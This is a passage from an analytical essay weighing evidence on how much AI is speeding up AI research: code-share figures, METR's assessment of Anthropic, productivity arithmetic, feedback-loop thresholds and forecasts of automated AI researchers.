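The point about markets is convincing for tasks that depend on how millions of people react, but those are only some of the tasks an AI might learn. Physics, engineering and mathematics don't depend on customers' preferences, and AI can practise at least parts of them in simulation. The evidence about piecemeal training is weaker too, because it describes the methods of early 2026. AI researchers would be looking for, among other things, better ways to carry skills over from one area to another.

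### Could AI research supply the missing skills later?

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Reed's argument is mostly about broad capabilities. AI research is the main exception to it, since an AI company can watch its own researchers at work and use its own products. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress, whereas advances in biology may require slower and more expensive feedback.

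So an intelligence explosion could begin in AI research even if Reed is right about everything else. It is less clear whether it would matter much to the rest of the world. AI that was extremely good at making AI, but little better than today's systems at anything else, would be a strange and limited result.

The feedback loop could also stall if AI's skills are too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes excellent at certain kinds of optimisation but not at finding every kind of improvement that software progress needs. That gap would slow AI research itself.

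Those who expect the broad skills to follow can argue that an explosion in AI research would produce much better learners. An AI system that could learn to manage a factory in a few days on site wouldn't need to know how when it left the laboratory. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a system, because they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

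But laboratories aren't that short of varied problems. Besiroglu suggested a good test to Patel, which is to give AI a video game released after its training ended and see whether it can finish the game. A company could buy thousands of games, develop learning methods on some of them and test the methods on the rest. It could do the same with unfamiliar programming languages or unpublished scientific data. If the methods kept working on new kinds of problem, that would be evidence against Reed. They might still fail at a negotiation, where the other side reacts and may be lying.

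Research might also ease a data shortage directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that most progress in algorithms lets models get more out of the data they have, which would make a shortage less serious. Reed cites two other writers who attribute most of the improvement to better data. These views have similar implications if AI researchers can produce the better data themselves, as they already do for mathematics and programming, but very different ones if it has to come from hospitals and construction sites.

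Even if it does, AI doesn't have to outcompete the people who work there. A trainee doctor needs patients and experienced colleagues but doesn't have to replace the hospital first. Companies already collect this kind of information from customers, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Reed mentions that a company could also build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would take a lot of time and money, but it would involve a small part of the economy.

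How long the practice would take depends on whether AI systems can learn in parallel. Suppose a job takes 10,000 practice attempts to master, and each attempt lasts a week. One worker would need 192 years. If 10,000 copies each made one attempt and pooled the lessons, they would need a week. But if the attempts had to be made in 100 rounds of 100, with each round building on the results of the last, they would take 100 weeks, or almost two years. Neither extra copies nor faster chips would shorten that.

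Reed's objection is therefore strongest for work in which each lesson takes a long time and depends on the one before, such as developing a drug or running a company through several product launches. For work with quick feedback, a few hundred sites might be enough. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so in general.

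The chip industry probably involves both kinds of work. AI could test many circuit designs in simulation, but learning to run a new factory takes months of production. AI would need far less physical practice than people do for software gains to shorten the delays in the chip loops, as in the rapid scenario, or for AI to master chip production soon after AI research, as Cotra expects. An explosion in software research would have to give AI the ability to learn with so little practice before the explosion stalled.

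## Measure how close AI is to outcompeting AI researchers

No company is likely to try working without its researchers, so outsiders have to judge from how much of the work AI does, how it compares with experts, and whether AI progress has sped up. In late 2026 the figures for AI's share of the work look the most dramatic, but an intelligence explosion would show up in the pace of progress.

### How much of the work AI does

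Chan and colleagues report two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of R&D work that AI did while people supervised it only at a high level grew from 1% to 26%.

The second figure is more useful because it covers research as well as code. The share of work that AI does nearly alone rose from 1% to 26% in five months, a 35-fold increase in the odds. If the odds grew at the same rate for another five months, the share would pass 90% by January 2027. Growth will probably be slower than that, because companies hand over the easiest work first. The figure also doesn't measure how important the work is.

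OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

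Most research projects take much longer than four hours. If a project needs five four-hour tasks in a row, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of succeeding at each, it will finish all five about 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it will finish all five about 31% of the time. A person who notices a failure and steps in can rescue the project, so agents like these can be very useful to a team but still get stuck quickly when they work alone.

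OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. This usage presumably costs OpenAI less than list price, but spending on this scale suggests that the agents do valuable work.

Other measures count only activity. In September, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. An agent that works all night and finds nothing still raises this ratio, because it measures running time rather than discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

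In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which covers the same period, OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with such metrics. It also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

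### Why a high share of code is not a high speed-up

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole project goes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. The gain is smaller if AI writes only part of the code, or if people have to explain what they want and check the result.

| What AI does to the coding | Time the whole job takes | Speed-up |
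|---|---|---|
| Writes 80% of it in half the time | 84% | 1.19 |
| Writes 80% of it instantly | 68% | 1.47 |
| Writes all of it instantly | 60% | 1.67 |

This arithmetic assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. When code takes less work to write, they can also take on projects that used to need too much programming, so they may gain more than the table shows.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the gain in researchers' productivity using Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If coding took only 40% of their time, the multiplier would be 8^0.4, or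 about 2.3.

The estimate of researchers' productivity hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time away from coding as it got faster, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to explain eight times as much code. They would have much more time for other work and end up 2.75 times as productive. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.8 would be enough, and they would end up 2.91 times as productive.

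It matters more whether the new code is as valuable as the old. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. Kwa adjusts for this, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. His central guess is 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

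More productive researchers still need compute for experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code makes researchers 2.83 times as productive but, with the same compute, makes progress only 1.77 times as fast.

People give a wide range of answers when asked how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. They probably spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

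People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about that much. METR (2026) had trouble measuring newer tools because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the later trial probably underestimates the benefit.

### Skill against experts

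Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, from October 2026, is the best test of research judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempt. If AI's advantage keeps doubling every three months, AI will be about nine times as compute-efficient as that human attempt by April 2027.

But the standard is lower than it sounds, because some problems had only two human attempts, and the better of two is unlikely to match what the best researcher at a frontier company could do. The confidence interval also goes down to 1.15, which would be a very small lead.

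Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from April in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time, roughly level with the humans. Judgement improved although Anthropic wrote that same month that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

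Debugging is a clearer weakness. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program or model perform better, but they often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This may be because an optimisation problem comes with a score to improve, whereas debugging starts with a fault whose cause is unknown. If research requires debugging, this weakness will limit how much AI can help with research, even if it is far better than people at everything else.

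Tests of this kind are also getting less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Timing experts on tasks that take days is slow and expensive, and METR had done it for only a few of its longest tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

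The most important measurement of pace comes from METR's study inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

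METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of data. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

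The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. As Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI adds 0.8 and the other factors add 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would progress at 1.2, which is 40% slower than its present pace.

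Anthropic would be fairly close to meeting Shulman's standard, which requires AI to contribute about as much to progress as people do. Parity in Cotra's sense is much further off, because it requires AI working alone to sustain more than 60% of the present pace. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could change soon.

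Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could discuss. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

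Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

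The small gap between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Was it AI or more chips?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that finding doesn't cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He estimates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

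Greenblatt's formula shows how that could happen. Doubling both research labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

This matters for choosing between the two claims because a software-driven explosion would have to happen without the extra chips. Most of Anthropic's acceleration came from the kind of feedback the AI-researcher claim relies on if METR is right, but much of it depended on outside suppliers if Tadepalli is right.

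The pace has also roughly doubled before. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began developing reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning. AI did little of the research then. One successful new method can apparently double the pace by itself, so the doubling at Anthropic isn't enough to show that AI caused it. However, METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of most of the earlier one.

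### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

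This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without making its progress much faster. It also makes it risky to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

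Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might do a lot of the work and still only keep progress at its usual pace. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it relies on a measured trend.

### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

A doubled pace could still be a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more compute. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

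- **The returns to research effort**, *r*. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research**, which is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. Nobody has measured this directly.
- **The effect of better software on AI**, which is about 6.5. In practice, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

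The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. This means that doubling software efficiency has to roughly double research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9% to their productivity. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

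The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it leaves out the part of research that depends on compute. Using Kwa's overall speed-up of 1.77 gives less than 4% per point, about a quarter of what the loop needs. Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which is only somewhat more pessimistic.

The threshold might also be too high. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates that cover all stages, and the faster one would cut the threshold in half:

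| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The loop would already sustain itself if AI's effect were at the highest estimate, 9%, and the threshold at the lowest, 7%. AI is probably still below the threshold, but the range is too wide to say much more. The figures for AI's effect are also all averages since early 2025, and the latest models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues likewise think that productivity gains have not reached the level an explosion needs but are likely getting close.

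### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

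The main evidence for moving the forecast earlier is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a good reason to move it, but perhaps not by this much. The public evidence of such a speed-up mostly covers well-specified tasks, and Google DeepMind's figures showed nothing similar.

Other forecasts and targets are a little later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do AI research projects lasting months. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Only Clark's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues clearly describe AI that would not need human researchers.

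These dates are for when AI might outcompete AI researchers, not for when an intelligence explosion might happen. If the AI-researcher claim is true, an explosion would follow.

### What would show that AI had passed the researchers without an explosion

To count against the AI-researcher claim, the evidence would have to show that AI had outcompeted the researchers and that progress then stopped accelerating.

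In Cotra's hypothetical test, a company fires all its technical staff, but a company could test the first part without doing that. It could give some research problems to AI alone and similar ones to people working without AI, allow both the same compute for experiments, and compare the results after six months. If AI consistently did better on important problems, including ones without a clear score, it would have passed the researchers in roughly the sense that parity requires.

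The second part would show up in the pace of AI progress. Suppose METR repeated its assessment every six months and found that progress was two, three, four, four and four times as fast as in the baseline period, while the models kept improving. That would mean AI had brought a large one-off speed-up. In an explosion, the multiples would keep growing, for example from two to three, five, nine and eighteen.

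We would then want to know why the pace had levelled off, because not every reason supports the whole-economy claim.

| What a company would see | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI researchers wait for chips, and progress speeds up whenever more arrive | Compute limits research, so AI has to outcompete at least the chip industry too |
| Experiments have enough chips, but each software improvement takes more extra work than the last one made possible | Returns to research effort are below 1 |
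| AI makes some parts of training much cheaper, but the total cost stops falling | People still have to improve the other parts |
| Test scores rise faster and faster, but messy work improves at the old pace | The explosion is confined to narrow skills |

Cunningham and colleagues call the third case a growth spurt. If two parts of training each use half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient. Even eliminating that part's compute entirely would only double the efficiency. Some parts have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast.

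This case would be weaker evidence against the AI-researcher claim than the first two, because AI would not yet have taken over all the research that matters. The narrow case would support the claim in one sense, since AI would still be improving itself at an accelerating rate, but the rest of the world might notice very little.

A company might also slow down on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. If the pace levelled off because companies agreed to slow down or governments required it, we would not learn whether an explosion was possible.

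Even without a deliberate slowdown, a plateau would be hard to recognise quickly. After about a year of data, METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to distinguish a pace that has doubled and levelled off from one that is still rising. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a yearly assessment might not detect the acceleration until much of it was over. Quarterly figures on the same index would be more useful, especially if companies also published how much compute their research used.
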